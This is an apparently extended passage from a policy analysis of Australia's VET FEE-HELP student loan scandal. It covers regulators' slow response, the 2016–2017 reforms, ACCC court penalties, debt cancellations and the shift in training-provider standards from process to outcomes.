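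Under the 2015 standards, each provider decided how much training to give, taking account of its students' existing skills, how it taught them and how many units they were taking. Auditors then had to mark whether the provider's strategy fitted the recommended range after allowing for these factors. A college could say that its students were experienced workers who needed less time. This was true for some colleges but much less likely for one that recruited door to door, and an auditor could only show that the claim was false by finding out who the students were.

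ASQA did not propose to abolish this allowance, but it wanted a common definition of "amount of training" that counted only supervised learning and assessment. It also wanted industry committees to be able to set a required amount where they saw a risk. Providers would then have a benchmark for new learners and would have to explain any departure from it.

ASQA also wrote that good providers were under increasing pressure to reduce quality or leave the market, because they could not compete with very short courses. This supports the view that bad training was driving out good, though the methods ASQA listed for the review did not include measuring this effect.

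### Payment checks that used the provider's own numbers

The education department's yearly check on loan payments had a similar weakness, since the estimates and the enrolments it compared both came from the providers. The Australian National Audit Office set out the results for each year:

| Year | Paid in advance | Loans providers reported | Overpayment, as share of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $24.7 million | $24.6 million | 0.08% |
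| 2010 | $114.4 million | $114.4 million | 0.03% |
| 2011 | $202.9 million | $202.6 million | 0.12% |
| 2012 | $320.8 million | $320.5 million | 0.11% |
| 2013 | $686.6 million | $681.6 million | 0.74% |
| 2014 | $1,745.1 million | $1,706.3 million | 2.22% |
| 2015 (not final) | $2,573.9 million | $2,901.3 million | −12.72% |

In four of the first six years the difference was about a tenth of 1 per cent or less. This made the scheme look very well controlled, but the match was close partly because providers could revise their payments during the year to reflect their actual recruitment. In 2015 the difference went the other way, because providers had reported far more borrowing than they had estimated. The department owed them a further $327 million and paid it when the problems with the scheme were already well known.

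A college that estimated 1,000 enrolments and later reported 1,000 would have a difference of zero, even if 250 of those people did not know they were enrolled.

The department's surveys of students at suspect providers found a similar share of unwitting enrolments. Some answers may be wrong, because some people forget what they signed and others may deny knowing about a debt they regret. But unlike the yearly comparison, the surveys drew on information that the providers did not control.

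Other parts of the payment process also became less thorough as the scheme grew. In the early years, officials wrote a detailed note on each payment, with a profile of the provider and the calculations. By 2013 one note covered several providers in little detail. By 2015 staff listed payments they considered low-risk in a spreadsheet, more than 20 at a time, with very little about how they had calculated the amounts.

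In 2012 the department commissioned a tool for identifying risky providers. Three years later, consultants concluded that the tool's indicators were unreliable and had given the department "false comfort" about the level of risk, and they advised it to stop using the tool. Simply checking the payments might have worked better, since they showed which private colleges were growing fastest. The audit office suggested concentrating on these fast-growing colleges, along with providers that had many disadvantaged students and low completion rates.

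In April 2016, a statutory declaration signed by the provider's chief executive replaced the ticked box. This made lying riskier, because a false declaration is a crime, but the provider still supplied the numbers.

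## Why the regulators acted late

By 2012 the federal government had received complaints that recruiters for loan-funded courses were targeting people with disability and offering gifts to those who enrolled, but it did not ban the gifts until April 2015. In the meantime, several agencies each saw part of the problem. The department saw the payments but made little use of what it knew.

### Warnings and responses

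The Australian National Audit Office reconstructed most of this sequence in its 2016 audit.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2012 | Abuses appear in Victoria, the first state to lend without the credit rule | The federal government agrees in April 2012 to drop the rule in every state |
| Late 2012 | An official impact statement describes the abuses and the lack of any power to stop them | Parliament drops the credit rule in November, without the recommended phase-in |
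| August 2013 | The government actuary writes that unrecoverable debt "may turn out to be substantial" | Lending rises from $699 million in 2013 to $1,757 million in 2014 |
| September 2013 | ASQA finds that 45 per cent of the providers whose websites it checked may be breaking marketing rules | The department takes little account of the review |
| June 2014 | Department officials call some providers' growth "untenable" | ASQA gets loan data in January 2015, and the two bodies sign an agreement in June 2016 |
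| November 2014 | New South Wales consumer officials urge the department to act quickly | The government bans gifts in April 2015 and misleading descriptions of the loans in July |

The officials' June 2012 review noted Victoria's higher participation and recommended dropping the credit rule everywhere. But the audit office later concluded that the government should have examined more closely what had gone wrong in Victoria.

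The Department of Industry, Innovation, Science, Research and Tertiary Education's *VET FEE-HELP Redesign 2012* (2012), the impact statement for the new law, treats low take-up as the main problem. Only 112 of about 2,000 providers teaching diplomas and higher courses could offer loans, and applications took 262 days on average. It mentions the targeting of people with disability later, in a list of gaps in the law. It compares only two options, changing nothing and redesigning the scheme in stages. Officials asked providers and others to estimate the costs and benefits, but nobody could.

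The warning came after the main decision, because the federal government had already promised the states in the April 2012 agreement to remove the credit rule. It is also uncertain whether the three-year phase-in would have prevented much harm, because officials listed the end of the credit rule among the legal changes, which were to come first, and wanted the extra time mostly for harder operational work such as data systems.

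ASQA's marketing review was a weaker warning than readers might infer from its headline figure. Staff examined 480 websites, 421 of which belonged to registered providers. The possible breaches they found ranged from small errors to conduct that could lead to a provider losing its registration. The review covered marketing in general and did not focus on student loans.

In June 2014, department officials gave a much more specific warning. They wrote in an internal minute that some providers had grown by "thousands of percent" in two years or less, and that they had serious concerns about the quality of the training. Payments to the Gurkhas Institute of Technology had risen from $5,342 in 2012 to $5.6 million in 2013. Such percentages can mislead, because a provider that joins late in one year will always seem to grow very fast in the next. Payments to the Pharmaceutical Society of Australia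 grew by 3,526 per cent, but to only $253,609. Officials could also have sorted the list by dollars, and they would have found the Gurkhas Institute and Careers Australia near the top.

The officials proposed giving ASQA each provider's payments, student numbers, course costs and completions. Their superior approved this but asked for a formal agreement between the two bodies, which took two years to sign. ASQA began receiving data well before then, in January 2015, after a delay of about seven months. It began its targeted audits of loan providers the next month.

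The department told the auditors that it had not realised how serious the problems were until late 2014, when providers confirmed their enrolments for the first half of the year. This is hard to reconcile with the June minute, although officials may have known that some colleges were growing too fast without knowing how many students the whole scheme would enrol. They also received unconfirmed enrolment data four times a year but seldom acted on it.

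Campus Morning Mail's *The VET student loans catastrophe will cost taxpayers $2.2bn*, published the day after the audit, suggested that officials could have avoided much of the loss by acting on the June 2014 concerns. That is plausible for part of the loss. But the actuary's estimate of inappropriate loans covers all of 2014 and 2015, so providers had issued some of them before June 2014, and much of the remaining loss came from borrowers with low incomes.

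### Staff and data

ASQA had far fewer staff per provider than the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, which regulates universities and other higher education providers. The audit office cited these 2013–14 figures from a government review, and the last two rows are calculated from them by division.

| | Higher education regulator | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | about 170 | about 4,000 |
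| Average staff | 99 | 211 |
| Budget | $20 million | $38 million |
| Staff per 100 providers | 58 | 5 |
| Budget per provider | $118,000 | $9,500 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a university is much larger than a typical training provider. Per student, ASQA had about $8 and the higher education regulator about $13, assuming 2022 student numbers are a fair guide to 2013. But auditors have to visit colleges one at a time, and a small college can need as much checking as a medium-sized one. In October 2014 the government gave ASQA another $13.7 million over four years, raising its budget by about 9 per cent.

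The department was short of people who could analyse data. In mid-2015 it found that its staff gave loan data low priority, made too many errors, lacked expertise and had a large backlog of requests. Senior managers mostly learned about the scheme from briefs that staff wrote each quarter for parliamentary hearings. A risk-scoring tool did not make up for the shortage of analysts, and consultants later said it gave "false comfort". The department also wrote a compliance strategy for 2015 to 2017 but never carried it out.

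Officials could have used complaints to decide which colleges to look at, but the department's database did not link complaints to its records on each provider. Of the 839 complaints the department counted in 2015, 703 had no follow-up or outcome on file by April 2016. The department said it considered a complaint properly handled if the student did not write again.

In the May 2015 budget the government gave the department $18.2 million over four years to police the scheme. That is about $4.5 million a year, or less than 0.2 per cent of what the scheme lent in 2015. The ACCC assigned about a tenth of its consumer protection investigators to loan providers, and five of the 19 cases it took to the Federal Court in 2015–16 concerned those providers.

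### What the law allowed

The department acknowledged in a 2016 discussion paper that a provider could seriously breach the loan rules and still be entitled to payment. The department could not search premises or seize documents, so its investigators depended on the provider's cooperation. If a provider appealed against ASQA's decision to cancel its registration, the department could do little while the appeal was under way. In 2012, a decision to withdraw a college's loan approval took effect only after it had been before Parliament for 15 sitting days, and the college could keep enrolling borrowers in the meantime. The impact statement proposed ending that delay.

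Mark Warburton, a higher education analyst, doubted in Campus Morning Mail that the right to payment was as strong as this implied. He asked how students who did not know they had enrolled, like those in the department's surveys, could have applied for a loan, and argued that the department had grounds to withhold money.

ASQA had stronger powers but had to use them slowly, following steps it described in its 2015 report on the targeted audits. After the 20 working days allowed for fixing problems, it had to tell a provider that it intended to impose a sanction, then consider the reply and any new evidence before deciding. The provider could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could consider further evidence and overturn the decision. ASQA also usually gave several months' notice of an audit, though it cut this to about five days for most of the targeted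 providers.

The last of the 21 targeted audits took place at the end of May 2015. By 20 October, ASQA had decided to cancel the registration of one provider, Unique International College, which could still appeal. Five cases remained open. ASQA had also warned the Phoenix Institute, which was not among the 21, that it intended to cancel the institute's registration. The department paid Phoenix $106.7 million for 2015.

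These procedures also protect colleges from mistakes. Most providers failed their audits at first but soon satisfied ASQA, so closing colleges after a first failure would have shut many that taught reasonably well and left their students without a course.

No single agency was responsible for the whole problem, and one complaint often involved ASQA, the department and the consumer agencies. ASQA could act on 67 of the 110 loan-related complaints it received in 2013 and 2014. It referred 22 to other bodies and closed 21 for lack of evidence. ASQA did not regulate brokers, and until 2015 its standards did not require providers to have formal agreements with them.

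### Weighing the explanations

People who have studied the scheme blame its failure on audits that checked the wrong things, too few audits, penalties that were too weak, or payments that were too attractive. The payments can explain why colleges behaved badly, but not why officials took so long to respond.

**The payments were too attractive.** The timing and location of the trouble support this. ASQA enforced the same standards on some 4,000 providers, but the loan scandal involved the 6 per cent or so that could offer loans, and the first signs came from the state that first dropped the credit rule. Growth was also fastest in courses that need little equipment. Enrolments of borrowers rose from 4,421 in 2012 to 36,116 in 2014 in the Diploma of Business, and from 3,599 to 30,482 in the Diploma of Management. Both increases were more than eightfold, while the total number of borrowers rose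 less than fourfold. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Regulation Impact Statement* for the government's October 2015 bill gives a similar diagnosis, listing opportunistic behaviour by some providers and agents as a cause of the growth.

But universities had been receiving payments of this kind since 1989, and their students' debts were growing more slowly. Universities had reputations to protect, usually selected their students, and faced a regulator with more staff per institution. The payments were therefore dangerous mainly when combined with easy entry and weak checks.

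**Auditors checked the wrong things.** ASQA audited Careers Australia in April 2015, after complaints about the college. The college said that it had recently changed how it enrolled students and had ended contracts with some recruiters. ASQA judged the practices in place at the time of the visit and found the college compliant, on condition that it report data on its students for a year. A college could therefore recruit badly for two years, reform shortly before a visit and pass, and the audit would not affect the loans it had already collected. ASQA found the college compliant in 15 of the first 16 targeted audits to finish, and it set extra conditions in eight of those 15.

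An outside test of graduates would have fixed only part of this. Fewer than a quarter of borrowers were finishing their courses in 2014, and people who never started a course could not be tested at the end of it. Asking a sample of enrolled people whether they knew about the course and were attending it would have been simpler and caught more of the loan abuse. ASQA showed this was feasible by interviewing students in its targeted audits, although only about a third of those it contacted agreed to talk.

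**Poor targeting explains more of the delay than a shortage of auditors does.** ASQA completed about 1,500 audits in 2013–14, and Australia had 254 loan providers at the end of 2014. ASQA could have audited each loan provider it regulated once a year with about a sixth of its audits, although audits with student interviews take longer than ordinary ones. But it spent most of its visits on applications, and it did not know which colleges were collecting the most money until the department sent data.

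In ASQA's 2015 project, three of the five large providers without complaints came through with no extra conditions, compared with four of the 16 selected because of complaints. ASQA concluded that complaints were a reliable sign of possible breaches. This is plausible, but five providers are too few to prove it, and those five had ten days' notice while the others had about five days.

The penalties were too weak. The department lacked some powers it needed, but it also left some of its existing powers unused. Even in 2016 it hardly used its power to pay risky colleges in arrears. In November 2015 it ordered every loan provider to publish its course prices or face a civil penalty. Ten months later, 23 per cent of loan-funded courses still had no price on the government's website, and the department had not penalised any provider.

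*All eyes on quality* (Braithwaite, 2018), a review of ASQA's legislation for the federal government, found no major deficits in the regulator's powers. Braithwaite wrote that the law already had "teeth" and that ASQA mainly needed data as close to real time as possible. Few Australian regulators had cancelled so many registrations in so short a time. By then, ASQA had moved to audits that put more weight on students' experience, so the finding is a better guide to 2018 than to 2013. It also covers only ASQA's powers, and the department's were weaker.

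The Senate committee that investigated private colleges in 2015 doubted that ASQA was fit for its task. ASQA said in its defence that it had never run the loan scheme and had acted within its powers once it identified the risk in late 2014. The audit office held the department mainly responsible, since it had put higher enrolments ahead of integrity. It also thought the department should have told the government sooner that the scheme needed tighter controls. The department accepted that the auditors had found significant problems and said it had been strengthening its administration since 2015. Simon Birmingham, by then the education minister, blamed the Labor government that had expanded the scheme. But that government lost office in September 2013, and lending grew most in the two years after.

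The evidence is strongest that attractive payments made the abuse spread so quickly, and that the failure to check whether students were real and studying let it continue. It is weakest that there were simply too few audits. To test this ranking, a researcher could compare complaints, fees and completions in each state before and after the credit rule ended, which happened in Victoria in 2009, in South Australia in July 2012 and in the remaining states later. Victoria opened its subsidised training to competition at about the same time, which would make the effect of the rule change harder to isolate there. A researcher could also match the dates of ASQA's audits with the department's monthly payments to see whether a college's loan income fell after an audit, and how much it collected between a first adverse finding and a final sanction. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

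## What stopped the growth in loans

Lending under VET FEE-HELP peaked at $2.9 billion in 2015, and the number of borrowers fell by 29 per cent the next year. The government began tightening the scheme with rules on recruitment in April 2015, added limits on payments in January 2016, and replaced the scheme with a much smaller one a year later.

### Recruitment rules in 2015

According to the Australian Government factsheet *VET FEE-HELP Reform* (2015), the ban on gifts began on 1 April 2015. From 1 July, providers were also banned from charging withdrawal fees and from calling loan-funded courses "free", and each needed a written contract with every agent.

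These rules made providers answerable for what brokers said on doorsteps, but the department still paid for enrolments, and in advance. Lending rose by 66 per cent in 2015. The yearly total doesn't show whether growth slowed after July, and some of the money went to students who had enrolled before the bans.

Abuses continued at some colleges after the first ban. Griffiths (2016), in *Bills Digest no. 41, 2016–17*, a Parliamentary Library briefing, judged that the ban on gifts "did not appear effective", because newspapers kept finding colleges that offered laptops. Between January and November 2015 the Phoenix Institute enrolled more than 11,000 students, misleading them into thinking that the courses and laptops were free. Captain Cook College removed safeguards from its enrolment and withdrawal processes on 7 September 2015, five months after the first ban. According to the ACCC's *Captain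 Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties*, about 5,500 people then incurred debts totalling more than $60 million, and around 86 per cent of them never logged in to their course.

### The freeze of January 2016

Parliament passed stronger measures on 3 December 2015, and they took effect on 1 January 2016. The main one capped each provider's loans for 2016 at its 2015 total. The department began paying the largest providers in arrears, and it could pause payments to any provider that performed badly.

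From the same day, providers also had to wait two business days after enrolling someone before accepting a loan form, and had to send an invoice 14 days before each census date. They had to check that students had finished school or could read and calculate well enough for the course. Because the debt now built up in stages, someone who learned of the loan from an invoice could withdraw before owing most of it.

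The number of students who borrowed fell to 193,868 in 2016. Karen Andrews, then the assistant minister for vocational education, cited the fall as proof that the government's measures were working.

The freeze cannot have caused the fall by itself, because lending would have stayed near $2.9 billion if every college had lent up to its limit. The freeze also gave the highest limits to the colleges that had grown fastest in 2015.

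Payment in arrears probably hurt colleges more, because many had little other income. Of 140 providers that reported their finances in mid-2015, 75 got more than half their revenue from the scheme and 23 got more than 90 per cent. Such colleges had been paying their staff and brokers with money the department advanced.

Some of the fall came from colleges that collapsed. If the 2015 figure includes all of Phoenix's students, that college's collapse accounts for about a seventh of the drop in borrowers. The new rules all began on the same day, so the yearly figures don't show how much each one contributed.

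### How VET Student Loans changed the incentives

The Department of Education and Training's *VET FEE-HELP Redesign* (2016), the impact statement for the next reform, compared redesigning the scheme with leaving it in place or giving students better information. Officials doubted that information alone would lower fees or raise completion rates. The government chose the redesign, which opened as VET Student Loans on 1 January 2017.

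| Part of the new scheme | Under VET FEE-HELP | What changed for a college |
|---|---|---|
| Loans only for listed courses | Any diploma or higher course | It could no longer pick courses just because they were cheap to run and easy to sell |
| Loan caps of $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000 per course | No cap per course | Students paid anything above the cap, so a high price could drive them away |
| Monthly payment in arrears, on enrolment data the college's finance chief had signed off | Monthly payment in advance, on the college's own estimate (for most colleges) | It had to pay for its own growth first |
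| Students confirm online, during the course, that they are studying | One loan form at the start | Enrolling people who did not know about it became easier to detect |
| Private providers apply again, with evidence of completions, industry links and finances | Registration and mainly financial checks | A poor record could cost it access to loans |
| No brokers, and no approaching prospective students | Brokers allowed | It could not spend savings on teaching to buy recruits |

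Officials set the caps by looking at what New South Wales paid for the same qualifications under its own training programme. The average fee for a full-time student in a Diploma of Salon Management was $32,941 under VET FEE-HELP, while the state's price was $6,330. Officials expected the $10,000 cap to cover up to 90 per cent of the study that loans had funded. A few expensive courses, such as aviation, got higher caps.

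The department proposed listing any course that at least two states subsidised or counted as a skills need, along with science and technology courses and courses required for an occupational licence. Griffiths objected that the law itself contained no such criteria, so a minister could drop a course at any time and leave a college without income.

From July 2017, students had to log in and confirm that they were still studying, but at first their loans went ahead even if they failed to confirm. A missing confirmation could prompt an investigation. Officials planned to make payments depend on students confirming once they had a new computer system.

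Cheap teaching was still profitable under the caps, as the worked example of two colleges shows. Suppose both now receive $10,000 a student and, without brokers, spend $1,000 of it on recruitment. The thorough college spends $8,500 on teaching and keeps $500. The minimal college spends $1,500 on teaching and keeps $7,500, which is $2,000 more than when it was paying for brokers and laptops. A low cap could also push a thorough college to charge students extra. But the minimal college now had to wait for students to come to it, and had to satisfy the department before it could offer loans.

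### Eight per cent of the cap

The Australian National Audit Office's *Design and Implementation of the VET Student Loans Program* (2018) found that the department had approved $343.9 million in loans between January 2017 and June 2018. This was 8 per cent of the government's two-year cap of $4.14 billion, or 11 per cent if the cap is reduced in proportion to 18 months. Lending averaged about $229 million a year, 92 per cent less than in 2015 and below the 2012 level.

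These totals leave out students who had started under the old scheme and chose to stay on it. The department expected about 50,000 people to do so in 2017, more than the 42,220 who took a new loan that year.

The auditors judged the design and launch of the new scheme "largely effective". A review in late 2017 suggested that students were passing at least 10 per cent more of their units than in the last four years of VET FEE-HELP, and average fees for the ten most popular courses had fallen. An ombudsman began taking student complaints in July 2017. By March 2018, students had made 48 complaints about the new loans and 5,193 about the old ones, but the old scheme had many more borrowers and years of accumulated grievances.

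The shortfall against the forecast is weak evidence that the new scheme overcorrected. The department had forecast the equivalent of 135,000 full-time students in 2017 because it assumed demand would stay close to the 2016 level. Recruiters had generated some of that earlier demand, so a scheme that excluded them ought to have had fewer borrowers.

The way the government launched the reform is better evidence that it went too far. Ministers rejected a slower introduction that would have allowed more consultation. The department published the final course list on 21 December 2016, 11 days before the reform took effect, and did not publish the manual for providers until May 2017. Some students had to switch courses to get a loan. Private providers at first had provisional approval for only six months, and told the auditors that they could not plan.

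Mark Warburton, a higher education analyst, concluded that the aim of controlling providers had "overridden almost every other consideration", according to Campus Morning Mail's *What happened after the great VET FEE HELP debacle*. Pat Forward of the Australian Education Union welcomed the end of the abuse but worried that vulnerable students now had nowhere to go, according to Skill Reporter's *Number of students taking on vocational education loans plummets in Australia*. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither shows how many students gave up on training. The department told the auditors in August 2018 that it had no clear data on why so few people were borrowing.

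The reform clearly stopped a lot of bad lending. It probably also shut out some people who would have studied seriously, but nobody knew how many. To find out, the department could have tracked whether students in courses that lost their loans enrolled elsewhere, paid their own fees or stopped studying.

### Colleges in court

The ACCC brought its cases under general consumer law, and the federal education department joined it in four of the five below.

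| College | Case began | Penalties and date | Repayment ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique International College | October 2015 | $4.165 million, October 2019 | None |
| Phoenix Institute and its marketing arm | November 2015 | $438 million, July 2023 | All funding linked to the conduct; Phoenix had received $106 million |
| Empower Institute | December 2015 | $26.5 million, September 2019 | $56 million |
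| Australian Institute of Professional Education (AIPE) | March 2016 | $153 million, December 2021 | About $142 million |
| Captain Cook College, its parent company and a former executive | November 2018 | About $30 million, 2025 | None announced |

Very little of this money was likely to reach the government. Empower, AIPE and Phoenix, which together account for about 95 per cent of the penalties, were already in liquidation. The ACCC said in *Record $153 million in penalties ordered against training college AIPE* that AIPE would not pay. The judge in the Phoenix case saw "no prospect" of payment and meant the fine to deter others, according to AAP's *Pressure tactics by college in bid to cash in on scheme*. The repayment orders only gave the government a claim on whatever the liquidators could find, and the ACCC's announcements give no figure for money recovered.

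Withholding payments worked better. Phoenix had claimed another $250 million that the government had not paid, and the court's orders ensured that it never would, according to the ACCC's *Record penalties of $438m ordered against Phoenix Institute and CTI*. Only nine of Phoenix's students had completed a course.

The penalty in the Unique case depended heavily on proving a pattern. The trial judge found that the college had a system of unconscionable conduct, but an appeal court set that finding aside in September 2018, so the penalty covered the treatment of only six people. According to SBS's *Unique International College made misleading and unconscionable representations*, Unique had received about $57 million for enrolments in 2014–15 alone, so the penalty was about 7 per cent of one year's loan income.

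The ACCC also settled with some colleges without a trial. Careers Australia, which ASQA had found compliant in 2015, made a legally binding promise to cancel enrolments and repay loans, but it went into administration in May 2017, according to TAG Alliances' *Vocational education and training industry service providers taught a lesson*.

### Cancelling the debts

Students still owed their debts after a college collapsed, unless the debts were cancelled. A scheme opened on 1 January 2019 for people whose provider had behaved improperly and who had not completed the units they were charged for. They could complain to the ombudsman, who could recommend that the department cancel the debt.

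By October 2019 the government had approved the cancellation of about $493 million in debt owed by some 38,000 students. By July 2023 the total since 2016 had reached about $3.4 billion for more than 185,000 students, an average of roughly $18,000 each. This total is more than the scheme lent in its peak year, and nearly three times the $1.2 billion in improper loans from 2014 and 2015 that the government actuary had expected to lose. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the actuary counted only money that students would not have repaid and the cancellations cover other years too. But they suggest that improper enrolment was much more common than the 2016 estimate implied.

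The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Notice VET FEE-HELP debt removal* lists well over a dozen colleges whose students had debts cancelled, including several colleges that the ACCC never took to trial. The cancellations cost taxpayers less than $3.4 billion, because many of these students would never have earned enough to repay.

### Payment rules, lawsuits and audits

Changes to how the government paid colleges probably did most to stop the growth. Lending kept climbing in 2015 under the new recruitment rules and fell once the payment limits began, though the entry tests and waiting period started at the same time. The drop after 2016 is easier to explain, because the caps and the course list applied to every college. Removing only the 14 problem providers that held over half the loans in 2014 would not have cut lending by 92 per cent.

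Lawsuits helped, mostly through their filing rather than the penalties, which began only in 2019, after VET FEE-HELP had closed to new students. The ACCC started four of its five cases between October 2015 and March 2016, just as borrowing began to fall, and Phoenix and AIPE failed afterwards. But the government had also refused to pay Phoenix's claims, which could have been enough to make it fail.

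ASQA's audits had the smallest direct effect. ASQA cancelled Captain Cook College's registration in 2017, after the college had largely stopped trading, and a tribunal took years to confirm the decision, according to The Sector's *ASQA welcomes decision against Captain Cook College for training provider de-registration*. ASQA had acted earlier against some other colleges, including Unique. VET Student Loans also let the department consider a private provider's audit history when deciding whether to approve it for loans, so a college with a bad record could lose its loan income even if ASQA had not closed it.

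## How the rules for training providers moved from process to outcomes

Audits did little to end the loan boom, and governments have since rewritten the rules that auditors enforce. The main part of the current rules, the Outcome Standards, took effect on 1 July 2025, and ministers presented it as a move away from checking paperwork. Australia had already tried to judge training providers by results in 2007, a year before vocational student loans began, but returned to more prescriptive rules in 2010.

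### The indicators of 2007

National rules for training providers date from 1992, according to VOCEDplus, NCVER's research database. In 2001 governments replaced the earlier arrangements with the Australian Quality Training Framework (AQTF), which state regulators applied so that a certificate from one state would count in the others. The National Skills Standards Council, a committee that developed training standards for federal and state ministers, describes in *Improving vocational education and training* (2013) how the emphasis then changed from prescription to outcomes and back again.

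| Rules | Start | What they stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AQTF, first version | 2001–02 | Detailed national requirements for registration |
| AQTF 2007 | July 2007 | Learners' results, reported through quality indicators, and continuous improvement |
| AQTF 2010 | 2010 | Fitness of owners, student records, financial audits of new providers |
| National standards | July 2011 | Documented strategies and processes, enforced by ASQA in most states |
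| 2015 Standards | 2015 | Training strategies, assessment and the provider's checks on its own marking |
| 2025 Standards | July 2025 | 23 outcomes with performance indicators, and separate administrative rules |

Charles Darwin University's *AQTF 2007 is here* (2007), a notice about the new framework, said providers could now have their quality judged "through the skills outcomes their learners achieve". The evidence would come from three quality indicators: learner engagement, employer satisfaction and competency completion. *Quality indications*, a guide from the Australian Council for Educational Research, said regulators would use the results, along with other data, to decide which providers to audit and how often.

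Surveys measured learner engagement and employer satisfaction. Students and employers responded to each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored as 0, 33, 67 and 100, and the provider's score was the average. If two students in ten disagreed that their trainers were good, six agreed and two strongly agreed, the score would be 67. ACER suggested that a difference of about ten points might be meaningful.

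Neither survey measured whether a graduate could do the job, and students who like their trainer may rate a course highly even if it teaches little. Competency completion seemed closer to a measure of results, but the provider's own assessors decided who was competent. ACER advised against comparing providers of different sizes in different industries and wanted response rates of at least 50 per cent. Both were sound recommendations, but they left regulators with few fair comparisons.

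By 2013 the National Skills Standards Council considered the indicator data "not useful in its current form", citing doubts about reliability, validity, timeliness and cost. Governments kept the indicators anyway. Under the 2015 Standards, providers had to consider them, alongside complaints and feedback, when evaluating their own training. Data meant to help outsiders judge a provider thus became one of the provider's own management tools. The 2025 standard on self-monitoring does not mention the indicators.

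The 2007 framework was in force when loans began in 2008 and when Victoria dropped the credit rule in 2009. The first abuses therefore appeared under rules that governments had described as focused on outcomes. This is only weak evidence against the claim that process audits caused the loan failure, because the 2007 indicators recorded opinions and the providers' own marking. They don't show what a real outcome standard would have done.

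### Back to strategies and procedures

After a review in 2008, governments tightened the framework in 2010 to protect students. Owners had to be "fit and proper persons", providers had to keep student records that could produce data in a national format, and new providers had to supply the results of financial audits. The concern with money and management was reasonable, because colleges had been failing and closing, which affected many thousands of students, but a college could meet these requirements and still teach badly.

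When ASQA took over in 2011, it enforced the Australian Government's *Standards for NVR Registered Training Organisations 2011* (the "NVR", or national VET regulator, is ASQA). An applicant needed "a defined strategy and procedures in place" for assessment, a strategy for meeting clients' needs, and a "defined process and mechanism" for supporting learners. It also had to submit a report assessing its own compliance. ASQA could judge most of this from documents. Existing providers had to meet a more direct requirement to provide "quality training and assessment".

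The council reviewed these rules in 2012 and 2013. People who made submissions complained that the standards focused on inputs and processes, although they were meant to focus on outcomes, and that business requirements overshadowed teaching. However, ASQA told the council that 97 per cent of its decisions to reject applications in its first year involved faults under the standards on training quality and on students' access and results. It mostly judged those faults from the provider's documents.

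The April 2012 agreement that extended student loans nationwide also committed governments to develop and pilot independent validation, in which people from outside a training provider would review how it marked its students. The 2015 Standards required an independent review only for courses that qualify trainers and assessors.

According to *Standards for Registered Training Organisations and VET Regulators*, the Department of Industry's 2014 impact statement for the 2015 rules, the department took over the review from the council and added new aims, including less administrative work for providers and employers. It also found that the existing standards came with about 175 pages of supporting documents, whose legal status was uncertain.

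The eight standards in the Australian Government's *Standards for Registered Training Organisations (RTOs) 2015* (2015) still emphasised the provider's strategies and systems, but some of their wording was already about results. Clause 1.1 required that training "enable each learner to meet the requirements for each unit of competency". An auditor could in principle have enforced that clause by checking what learners could do.

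### Student-centred audits

In 2016 ASQA changed its audits without waiting for new standards. According to its fact sheet for providers (ASQA, 2017), auditors now followed five phases of a student's experience: marketing and recruitment, enrolment, support and progression, training and assessment, and completion. They could survey and interview current and former students before, during or after a visit.

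ASQA also planned each audit around the provider's risks. Staff could look at complaints, earlier audit results, enrolment data, media reports, the use of brokers, and how much government money the provider received. ASQA had not received data on loan payments until 2015, which was one reason it had missed the fastest-growing colleges, and the new method dealt with this. A provider that failed an audit might also have to remedy the harm to students, when before it had usually only had to correct its documents.

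ASQA (2017) reported that independent evaluators endorsed the method, including its focus on what providers actually did "rather than systems and processes", and found it more effective for acting against poor providers. The evaluators also found wide support among providers, which is weaker evidence because providers can like an audit for many reasons.

The rules had not changed, and providers still had to meet all of the 2015 Standards. An auditor checking the same clause on recruitment might read a marketing policy in 2014 and interview a former student in 2017. So the kind of rule was not the only thing that determined how much an audit relied on the provider's own files. Auditors could learn from student interviews that nobody had taught a course, or that a recruiter had lied about its cost. Interviews were less useful for finding out whether a graduate in aged care could move a patient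 safely, because students who have had little training may not know what they missed.

### A regulator cannot mandate quality

In the 2018 review of ASQA's legislation, Braithwaite welcomed the new audits. Braithwaite argued that a regulator "cannot mandate quality", and distinguished quality from sufficiency, the minimum a provider must reach to stay registered. For the next stage, Braithwaite proposed that ASQA enforce the minimum and remove providers that harmed students. With providers above the minimum, ASQA should look at how well they set higher standards for themselves, check whether they met those standards, and offer praise or advice accordingly.

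The argument is based on the providers Braithwaite saw, the vast majority of which seemed committed to good training. Many complained about paperwork and about auditors who disagreed with one another. Detailed quality rules would add to their work without making anyone teach better. If ASQA relied more on conversation and on partners such as employers and professional associations, it would have more time for the hard cases.

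This argument is persuasive for a college whose owners want to teach well, but much weaker for the minimal college in the earlier example, which earned more for every hour of teaching it cut. Such a college can set itself modest goals, meet them and report that it has improved. Braithwaite knew that some recent entrants had come to game the funding system, and expected ASQA to use its sanctions on them. But ASQA first had to tell the two kinds of college apart, and both could produce a convincing plan for improvement.

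Braithwaite also proposed a check that could have helped, in which experienced "Master Assessors" would provide "essentially external assessment" in high-risk industries. ASQA could also use them to examine a provider's success with its students. The Australian Government welcomed the report and its 23 recommendations, but the Outcome Standards contain no such role.

The idea that providers should test themselves became part of the rules under the name "self-assurance". The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025), which accompanies the Outcome Standards, describes self-assurance as providers testing whether they meet the standards, making adjustments and continuously improving. The idea predates the name, because the 2011 rules required applicants to assess themselves and the 2015 rules required providers to monitor their own training.

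Standard 4.4 of the 2025 rules, on self-assurance, requires a provider to have a system for evaluating its own performance, show how the results lead to improvements, and have a way to collect and analyse data, including any feedback from students and from employers of former students. Suppose a college surveys its students each year, finds that 85 per cent are satisfied, discusses the results at a management meeting and improves its website. It could plausibly meet all three requirements without learning whether its graduates are competent. The college must also meet the other 22 standards, but the evidence for those comes largely from the college too.

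New Zealand uses a version with more outside scrutiny. Its regulator's "external evaluation review" combines outside evaluation with efforts to help providers assess themselves better. NCVER called this approach "worthy of attention".

### The 2025 instruments

The Australian Government's *Outcome Standards for NVR Registered Training Organisations* (2025) contain 23 standards in four "quality areas".

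| Quality area | Standards | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training and assessment | 8 | Structure of training, industry advice, assessment, credit for earlier learning, facilities |
| Student support | 8 | Information, suitability of the course, support, disability, diversity, wellbeing, complaints, appeals |
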